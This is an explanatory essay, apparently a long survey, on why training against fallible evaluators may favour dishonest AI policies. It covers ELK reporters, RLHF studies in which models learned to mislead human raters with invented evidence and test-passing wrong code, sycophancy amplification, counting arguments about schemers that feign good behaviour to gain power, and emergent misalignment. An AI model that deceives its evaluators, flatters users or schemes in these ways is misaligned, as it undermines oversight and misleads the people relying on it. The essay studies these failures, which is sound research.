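Now suppose that all 50 mistakes come from the engineer approving every program that mishandles leap years. The human-pleasing reporter can learn this and approve those programs too, so it scores 1,000, while the honest reporter still scores 950.

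A pattern alone isn't enough to give the human-pleasing reporter an advantage. If the engineer misses the leap-year flaw only 40 percent of the time, calling such a program incorrect still matches the verdict 60 percent of the time, so both reporters do best to call it incorrect. Friedl and colleagues' definition of a learnable mistake takes this into account. An evaluator makes one if, for some question in training,

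most probable value of E ≠ most probable value of Y

given what the model observes. Here E is the evaluator's verdict and Y is the true answer. With two possible verdicts, the evaluator has to be wrong more than half the time on some recognizable kind of question.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model with the best possible score is dishonest. The score rewards matching the evaluator, so the best policy gives the evaluator's most probable verdict. A sufficiently capable and well-informed model believes the most probable truth, which differs from that verdict when the mistake is learnable. Unlike the impossibility theorem for perfect evaluators, this result doesn't depend on the training strategy being indifferent between the two reporters, because the score favors the dishonest one.

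Friedl and colleagues conclude that such a model must be the human-pleasing reporter, which they say guarantees undesirable generalization. The proof shows this only for the training questions. A model that reports honestly on everything except leap years would also score 1,000, tying with the full human-pleasing reporter, and the two could behave very differently on new kinds of code. Learnable mistakes therefore prevent a completely honest reporter from being among the top scorers, but they don't determine what else a top scorer will be dishonest about.

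The theorem also covers only models with the best possible score. The honest reporter averages 0.95 against 1.00, but a KL penalty does not settle this near-tie in its favor. On the leap-year programs, the engineer's wrong verdict scores a full point more than the honest one, far above the threshold of 0.22. The reporters give the same answers on the other 950 pieces of code, so switching between them there changes neither the score nor the penalty. If the starting model gives the honest verdict on leap-year programs 90 percent of the time, the KL-optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives the engineer's wrong verdict more than 99.9 percent of the time. Making the flaw rarer in training would slow the approach to this optimum but not change it.

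### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An early experiment with human evaluators found that models could learn to exploit the evaluators' mistakes during training without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

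For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they gave a point to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule after observing that their evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests.

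People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
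|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply being less careful.

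For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the training reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment shows that training can favor convincing mistakes, but it doesn't show that the models knew the right answers and withheld them. A small model that can't solve a problem has no correct answer to withhold, so learning to present its guesses more persuasively may be the easiest way to raise its score. Xu interprets the result as a sudden jump from a faithful style to a misleading one, but the measurements before and after training fit a gradual change equally well.

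A similar problem occurred publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it is consistent with a shift in the balance between rewards noticeably changing a model's behavior.

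### When does scored training increase agreement?

Agreeing with a user's false belief, known as *sycophancy*, is a dishonest way to please an evaluator that is relatively easy to measure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training with a KL penalty makes it more common. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user's mistake. At the KL optimum, this probability changes by

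p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. If m₁ is larger than m₀, agreement increases, and if it is smaller, agreement decreases. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, so a modest bias in the scores then has little effect.

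When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and whether agreement becomes more or less common depends on the *mean reward gap*, which is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. A smaller β makes training stronger and gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and becomes more common at β = 5. At β = 2, the corrections that score 5 get enough weight to make agreement less common.

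Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. Some of their prompts added a user's mistaken belief to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that supported the user's position and 64 that aimed to be accurate. The researchers then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. This proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

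The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimizing for the reward changes a model's outputs. They sampled several replies from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less likely on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

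The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because the instructions that produced agreement could also have produced warmer or more confident replies, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. The average score favored agreeing with the user on some prompts but correcting the user on most, so the same kind of training can make a model more or less honest, depending on the question.

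The gap also doesn't depend on how often raters prefer agreement alone. A standard reward model represents preferences as log-odds, which give extra weight to lopsided results. Suppose 80 percent of agreeing replies beat a correction 70 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent are poor and win only 2 percent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in about 56 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.10. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will give agreeing replies a lower average score than the correction.

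Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate replies to their own prompts, as with thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot, because a user with a misconception may prefer a reply that shares it. They suggest that separate raters would reduce this bias, although a separate rater can hold the same misconception or favor the more supportive reply.

### Why strong models don't copy every mistake

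In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a small language model label examples and then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model ended up better than the small one, so it had not learned every predictable mistake in the labels. Copying a label is like giving the answer that an evaluator would mark correct, although these experiments used supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

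They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, and the larger model reaches 70 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80 percent when trained on true ones, it has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with the labels raised this to nearly 80 percent of the gap. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes.

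The results were much weaker when the larger model had to learn people's preferences between chatbot answers, a task closer to training a reward model. Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may already be good at predicting what people would say.

Later work helps to explain when a student outperforms its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect doesn't require a pretrained language model. In the simple networks it studied, a large student can outperform the small teacher whose labels it learns from, provided that training stops early enough. Goel and colleagues, who measured the similarity between AI judges and the models they judged, also found that weak-to-strong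 training produced larger gains when the supervisor and the student were less alike. This suggests that the student benefits from knowledge the supervisor lacks.

These findings don't contradict Theorem 5.1, because the theorem describes models that have learned everything the scores reward. A student that stops training early, or can't predict its supervisor's mistakes, may score higher by answering correctly than by trying to copy those mistakes.

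In the engineer example, copying can lose more points than it gains. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 40 of the 1,000 programs, and the best rule the model can find for predicting these mistakes picks out 100 programs, including 30 of the 40. If the model approves all 100, it gains 30 points where the engineer was wrong and loses 70 where the engineer correctly rejected the program, so it would score higher by reporting honestly. If a more precise rule picks out only 40 programs, including the same 30, the model gains 30 points and loses 10, so copying scores higher than honest reporting.

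If the engineer is wrong about a fraction q of the programs that a rule picks out, copying changes the expected score on each by 2q − 1. Without a penalty, training favors copying when q is above one half. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the honest verdict 90 percent of the time, 2q − 1 has to exceed 0.22 for the wrong verdict to become more common than the honest one, so q has to exceed about 0.61.

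A weak supervisor's mistakes may often fall below this threshold, because they look random to a student that is better at the subject. Human mistakes are easier to predict when they come from a common misconception, a preference for agreement or a habit of running only simple tests. A more capable model may also find more precise rules for predicting them. Greater capability could therefore help a model avoid its evaluator's mistakes early in training and exploit them later.

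## Would a preference for simple or fast computation pick the honest reporter?

If the evaluator makes no learnable mistakes in training, the honest reporter and the human-pleasing reporter give the same answer to every training question, so the starting model's preference for some answers over others can't separate them. They differ only in how they compute their answers, so anything that decides between them has to depend on that computation.

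Inductive bias can choose between policies that the evaluator scores identically. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes it as whatever makes a learning process favor one solution over another apart from the data. The report distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could matter. A simple rule may need fewer of the network's weights, leaving more of them free to raise the score, which helps only while the score can still rise. Or training may favor simple rules regardless of their effect on the score, in which case simplicity can break an exact tie.

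Developers can create a preference of the second kind by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ · penalty

The first term counts answers that the evaluator marks wrong, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total, however small λ is. A larger gap between the penalties also gives some protection against evaluator mistakes. Suppose a wrong mark counts as 1, and the penalty term is 0.002 lower for the honest reporter. The honest reporter then has the lower total as long as learnable mistakes affect fewer than 2 training questions in 1,000. Christiano and colleagues studied the error-free case first partly because a bias that favored honesty there would also do so when the evaluator made some mistakes.

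They examined five penalties and found a counterexample to each, meaning a possible predictor for which the penalty would favor a dishonest reporter.

### Penalizing complexity

The human-pleasing reporter has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it, while the honest reporter needs only a translation for each human concept. A penalty on complexity therefore seems to favor the honest reporter, especially if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The honest version then needs to translate only a few concepts, but the human-pleasing version still needs most of the human model.

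A very large predictor is the counterexample, because the translation may grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. This is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid objects. The reporter needs longer and longer instructions for recognizing a person if the predictor instead represents molecules, atoms or physical fields.

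Their Game of Life example shows how the comparison reverses. The honest reporter has to store each object's pattern of cells, so its storage grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human-pleasing reporter stores only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that this grows more slowly. Suppose that for patterns of n cells, the honest reporter needs n units of storage and the human-pleasing one needs 500 + 10√n.

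| Cells in the patterns | Honest reporter | Human-pleasing reporter | Reporter the penalty favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 600 | honest |
| 500 | 500 | 724 | honest |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 816 | human-pleasing |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | human-pleasing |

Past the crossover at about 780 cells, the penalty pushes training toward the wrong reporter, and a stronger penalty would push it harder in that direction.

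The human-pleasing reporter might also be simple and fast from the start. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a model of people, and the reporter may be able to reuse it. This seems likely in a language model, which learns from human writing. But a language model may also represent everyday concepts in a form that is easy to read off, which would make the honest reporter simple and fast too.

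### Penalizing computation time

A penalty on computation time also seems to favor the honest reporter, because it can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The human-pleasing reporter has to work out what a person would make of the whole scene, even to answer one question.

But looking things up takes longer in a larger predictor. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, finding the diamond may require checking many of them. If the human-pleasing reporter's work stayed fixed, the honest reporter would become the slower of the two, the same reversal as with complexity.

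The other reporter's work might not stay fixed, because drawing the best conclusion from evidence can be extremely hard even within a simple picture of the world. On hard questions, the honest reporter could save a lot of time by reusing the predictor's work. This would help only if the training set included questions that were hard to answer from the video but already solved by the predictor. A question about an encrypted message might not help, because both reporters might fail to answer it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would make the honest reporter consistently faster, and they considered penalizing computation time more promising than penalizing complexity.

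### Penalizing the use of late results

The predictor computes the video last. The human-pleasing reporter needs that video, while the honest one can use earlier results, such as the diamond's position. The third penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

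Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the human-pleasing reporter has to wait until the predictor has computed whether any clue will appear on video.

In the counterexample, the predictor computes what people will believe before it computes what is true. A thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. Once the hack is in place, it's certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft happens. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut causes no errors in training,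 where people are always right, so the penalty favors it over full honesty if it ever saves time there.

### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

The honest reporter's translation fits only one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but those variables would mean something else in a different predictor. The human-pleasing reporter needs only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them the same way. The fourth penalty therefore grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with.

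A human-pleasing reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like. Before each answer, it checks a few details of the predictor and replies with nonsense if they don't match. It then works with only one predictor, like the honest reporter, and the checks take little time.

A penalty on complexity might prevent this trick, since memorizing a predictor takes storage, but it could fail if an enormous predictor has a short description. The Game of Life, for example, has the same three rules whether its grid has a hundred cells or a trillion. Memorizing the rules of such a predictor could take less storage than the honest reporter's translation.

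### Penalizing inconsistent answers

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many scenes. The human-pleasing reporter's answers each look plausible, but together they can form a pattern that reveals the reporter isn't honest.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This helps to corrupt the camera, and the predictor's calculations reflect this. Among these plans, 49 percent involve tampering and, independently, 1 percent stop the thief, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. People notice the memory access but don't understand it. They expect only 1 percent of these plans to involve tampering and 1 percent to stop the thief, so when the diamond looks safe, they think the two explanations are equally likely.

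The human-pleasing reporter copies this reasoning. On average, it gives a 25 percent chance of tampering and a 25 percent chance that the diamond is safe. If the two were independent, both would be true about 6 percent of the time, but the reporter puts that chance below 1 percent because either one is enough to explain the video. The honest reporter gives a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance that the diamond is safe. It puts the chance of both at about 0.5 percent, as independence would predict. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would therefore favor the honest reporter.

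A more sophisticated bad reporter could anticipate such checks and adjust its answers to remove the telltale correlations. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, and finding out might require running the huge predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, running this smaller model many times could still take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may well give honesty a large advantage.

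### What the prize entrants tried

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the report, invited proposals from the public. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had already listed. The center then described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

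Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers should help more, because they contain information that a person couldn't get from the video. But a reporter can pass on information without telling the truth, for instance by using different wordings of the same answer as a code. Some entrants prevented this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The reporter could still encode information in its choice among stories that fit the video equally well, for example by making up events on the far side of the Moon. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like that, but the video may also leave open whether someone tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as code too.

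Another approach was to require that small changes in the world cause only small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then halves the time on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, but the human-pleasing reporter says the diamond is gone on the ninth and safe on the tenth.

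To penalize this jump, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the honest reporter's answers can jump too, possibly more than the human-pleasing reporter's.

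A third group proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. For a simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer. If each later step is small, updating the translation could incur a smaller penalty than switching to a model of human beliefs. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles machine learning researchers' common hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest.

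This preference may fail if a predictor develops a completely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking gliders and later start tracking individual cells as well. The new method may improve its predictions very little at first, but an honest reporter needs a new translation for it. Adding a model of human beliefs could be simpler or faster to compute than adding that translation. The reporter would then be honest about what the predictor represents in the old way and human-pleasing about what it represents in the new way.

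### What a counterexample proves

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, however unlikely. They worry that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that focusing on the worst case may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

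The counterexamples therefore leave open whether a complexity penalty would pick the honest reporter in the networks that developers train. That depends on how hard it is to translate from those networks compared with modeling people, and none of the counterexamples measures either difficulty.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were hopeful. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favored the honest reporter, but several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

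The Alignment Research Center later changed its approach. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes looking for the usual reason why a model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by one of the center's researchers, says that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly "on the back burner". The center now works mainly on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, including rare failures that might never appear in a test. Its website still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda.

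### Do bad policies win because there are more of them?

Some researchers try to predict the outcome of a tie by counting policies instead of comparing two reporters. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Carlsmith applies this to *schemers*, models that do well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins or earning reward. A schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to perform well for now. So among high-scoring models, there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer. By what Carlsmith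 calls the *strict counting argument*, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts that training is likely to produce a schemer just because schemers outnumber non-schemers. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still eat at the Mexican one. Training might likewise favor one class of model as a whole. Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. Suppose, using Carlsmith's invented ratio, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, and that each step of training can halve the number of candidates. Then 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. This calculation assumes that something pushes training toward non-schemers. If the scores tie, the push has to come from something else, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

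Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. In this version, he claims only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

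19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so their absence must have another explanation. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network with similar weights that scored 98.5 percent.

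Belrose and Pope extend the criticism to the hazy version, since one could equally say that there are many ways to memorize the training data. They also object to counting goals at all, because this treats the goal as a separate part of the model that could be swapped for another. They expect training to produce a collection of habits that people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

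### Counting settings instead of policies

Several commenters on the essay replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Simple functions usually correspond to more settings, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalize.

Suppose a toy network has 20 weights, each either 0 or 1. A rule that depends on only 3 of the weights leaves the other 17 free, so 2¹⁷, or 131,072, settings produce it. A rule that depends on 10 weights leaves 10 free, so only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings produce it. One good rule of the first kind is more common than 100 bad rules of the second kind combined, which have 102,400 settings, but less common than 200 of them, which have 204,800. Whether the good rule is more common therefore depends on both the number of bad rules and the complexity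 of each one.

One commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that any probability calculation over a finite set involves counting with weights, and that bad policies still outweighed good ones under every reasonable weighting he had tried. The latter claim is a judgment about how real training weights policies, and the discussion gives no measurements to support it.

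A commenter who defended the counting argument conceded that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. If real training favors fast computation, this counts against scheming, though the commenter thought the effect might be tiny. Belrose and Pope point to evidence that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a chance to act. These arguments may not apply to the human-pleasing reporter, which isn't necessarily a schemer. It needs a good model of what people would conclude, but no long-term goal or plan to turn on its developers.

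To predict a bad policy from a count, one has to show that bad policies together get more weight under real training, not just that there are more of them. Belrose and Pope's evidence also has to apply to the choice between the honest and human-pleasing reporters. The addition example shows that networks prefer a regular rule to a patternless one, but both reporters follow regular rules, so it doesn't show which one a network would learn.

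## What have experiments found about which tied policy training produces?

Researchers can find out which of two rules a network learns by training it on examples that fit both, then testing it on examples where the rules disagree. In the best-controlled experiments, the two rules scored exactly the same in training. In others, one rule scored slightly higher or nobody measured whether it did, so a difference in score may have influenced which rule the network learned.

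### A hundred copies of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, all from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT, both of which were random.

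A model judging whether one sentence implies another can work out who did what to whom, or it can answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut often works, but it fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

On ordinary new sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, where guessing would score 50 percent, they scored from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. The lowest-scoring copies took the shortcut every time.

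The tie was close but not exact, since any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the ordinary test sentences on average. The copies shared their data, learning algorithm and pretrained weights, which leaves chance as the explanation for the spread. The effect of chance was limited, though, because the copies behaved much alike on five of the six main categories of trick sentences.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examined where the copies diverged, partly by attaching one copy's early layers to another's later layers. The copies seemed to build similar, generally useful features in their early layers and to diverge only in the final ones, where some relied on grammar and others on the shortcut.

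McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 2018, that trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an artificial training set that was ambiguous between two rules. Some types learned the same rule every time. In others, the rule depended on chance, with some copies strongly preferring one rule and the rest strongly preferring the other.

### Do current models vary as much?

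BERT is tiny by today's standards. Some newer evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results for 12 open models, 11 of them fine-tuned with two random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. Of those 11, two became broadly misaligned with both seeds, six with neither, and three with only one. The three inconsistent cases are weaker evidence of chance than they look, because in each, both runs shifted the model in the same direction and only one result was statistically significant. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effects were 0.99 and 2.06 points, and the smaller one narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.051).

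In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran an experiment closer in scale to McCoy and colleagues'. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, 60 times from the same weights on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts asked the model about itself. After each answer, the model rated it from 0 to 9, and the rating became the reward. Half the runs used one wording of the rating question and half used another, and neither wording included any criteria.

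The runs produced very different models. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and the styles of answer included a blissful one and one like a Party loyalist's. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, models from different runs gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

Many answers probably had tied scores at the start. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade 248 of its answers, it gave a single number for 71 of them, and 42 of those were 9s. But the runs didn't stay among policies with equal scores, because the model was its own evaluator. Changing the model's character could also change which answers it rated highly, which may have amplified small accidents. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately.

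### Red things or crosses?

A maze experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has a much cleaner coverage tie. An agent moves through a small maze that contains one object, such as a red cross. It earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other move. If it arrives on its sixth move, it earns 0.5, whether it was looking for red things, crosses or any object.

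Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second object, producing another 96. To separate the tied goals, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, such as a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

The reward said nothing about these choices, so the agents could have wandered or chosen inconsistently. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a number for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with the formula

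P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Here the scores describe the agent's preferences, not the reward it earned. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent is expected to choose A about 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the others. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that the reward did not select.

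Shape mattered more than color, as earlier research on this type of image-processing network had found. Being a cross was the most influential feature and being black the least. This inductive bias decided which of the exactly tied policies training produced.

Training history mattered too. Agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would learn to value rings much less than an agent trained on a black cross and then a red ring. Reversing the order of the objects could significantly change the final preferences.

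These effects were regular enough that, in this small environment, an agent's training history could be used to predict behavior that the score did not determine. Brown and Young built a model with a few variables representing what an agent values, and simulated how training on each object would change them. They fitted the model to data from 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted these agents' choices well and also worked for types of training it had not been fitted to.

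An agent that reaches the wrong object may be lost, so experiments like this need to check that the agent is competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked this in mazes where an agent should find cheese that often lies in a corner or on a dish. All the training methods did well on levels where the intended goal agreed with the substitute goal of reaching the corner or dish. On levels where the two goals differed, agents that did poorly at the intended goal did well at the substitute, so they could still navigate but had learned a different goal.

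### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Language models also learn biases toward some tied policies over others, and emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on bad medical advice. A narrow policy of giving bad advice only about medicine fits the training examples, but so does a broad policy of behaving badly on every subject, because the examples are all medical. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the broad policy.

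*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that the network can represent the narrow policy, which rules out one explanation for this result. The researchers added a KL penalty to keep the model's behavior on prompts from other subjects close to what it had been. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions.

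Their follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the broad solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient". A solution is more stable if random changes to the weights do less harm to its performance on the training task, and more efficient if it achieves the same performance with a smaller change to the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, so it is likely to reach the more efficient solution first. Experts had not foreseen the broad effect, according to a survey the researchers cite.

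It is less clear that the two policies tied. The narrow policy has to recognize which questions are medical, and a commenter on the 2025 post suggested that its mistakes could add a large loss. When the model fails to recognize a medical question, it gives the bad advice in the training example a low probability, so the loss on that example is high. If this happens on one question in 200 and adds 4 units of loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.02. The broad policy never makes this mistake, so it would score slightly but consistently better. Another commenter argued that a rule with a condition is harder to learn than a change of personality, though some personalities also include conditions, such as cheating only on hard problems.

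*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a better-behaved solution with a similar or lower training loss, but found no strong example. One may still exist, since a search over schedules tries only a few of the paths that training could take. With BERT, by contrast, rerunning the training was enough to get very different behavior.

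The same researchers could use the original model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, to predict how the fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found a similar pattern in all 12 settings it tested. Misalignment spread less to questions that were farther from the training examples in the original model's activations. The original models' own behavior showed almost no such relationship, with a correlation of about −0.1.

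The reported figures come from the layer with the best correlation, so the prediction probably looks somewhat stronger than it would for a layer chosen in advance. Still, in both papers the starting model seems to determine whether the effects of narrow training spread and where they spread to.

### Models that do what they think the grader wants

None of the experiments so far involves a policy that tries to predict its evaluator. Suppose two models each notice that they could pass a program's tests by hard-coding the expected answers. One writes a proper program because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the hard-coding, while the other does so without thinking about graders.

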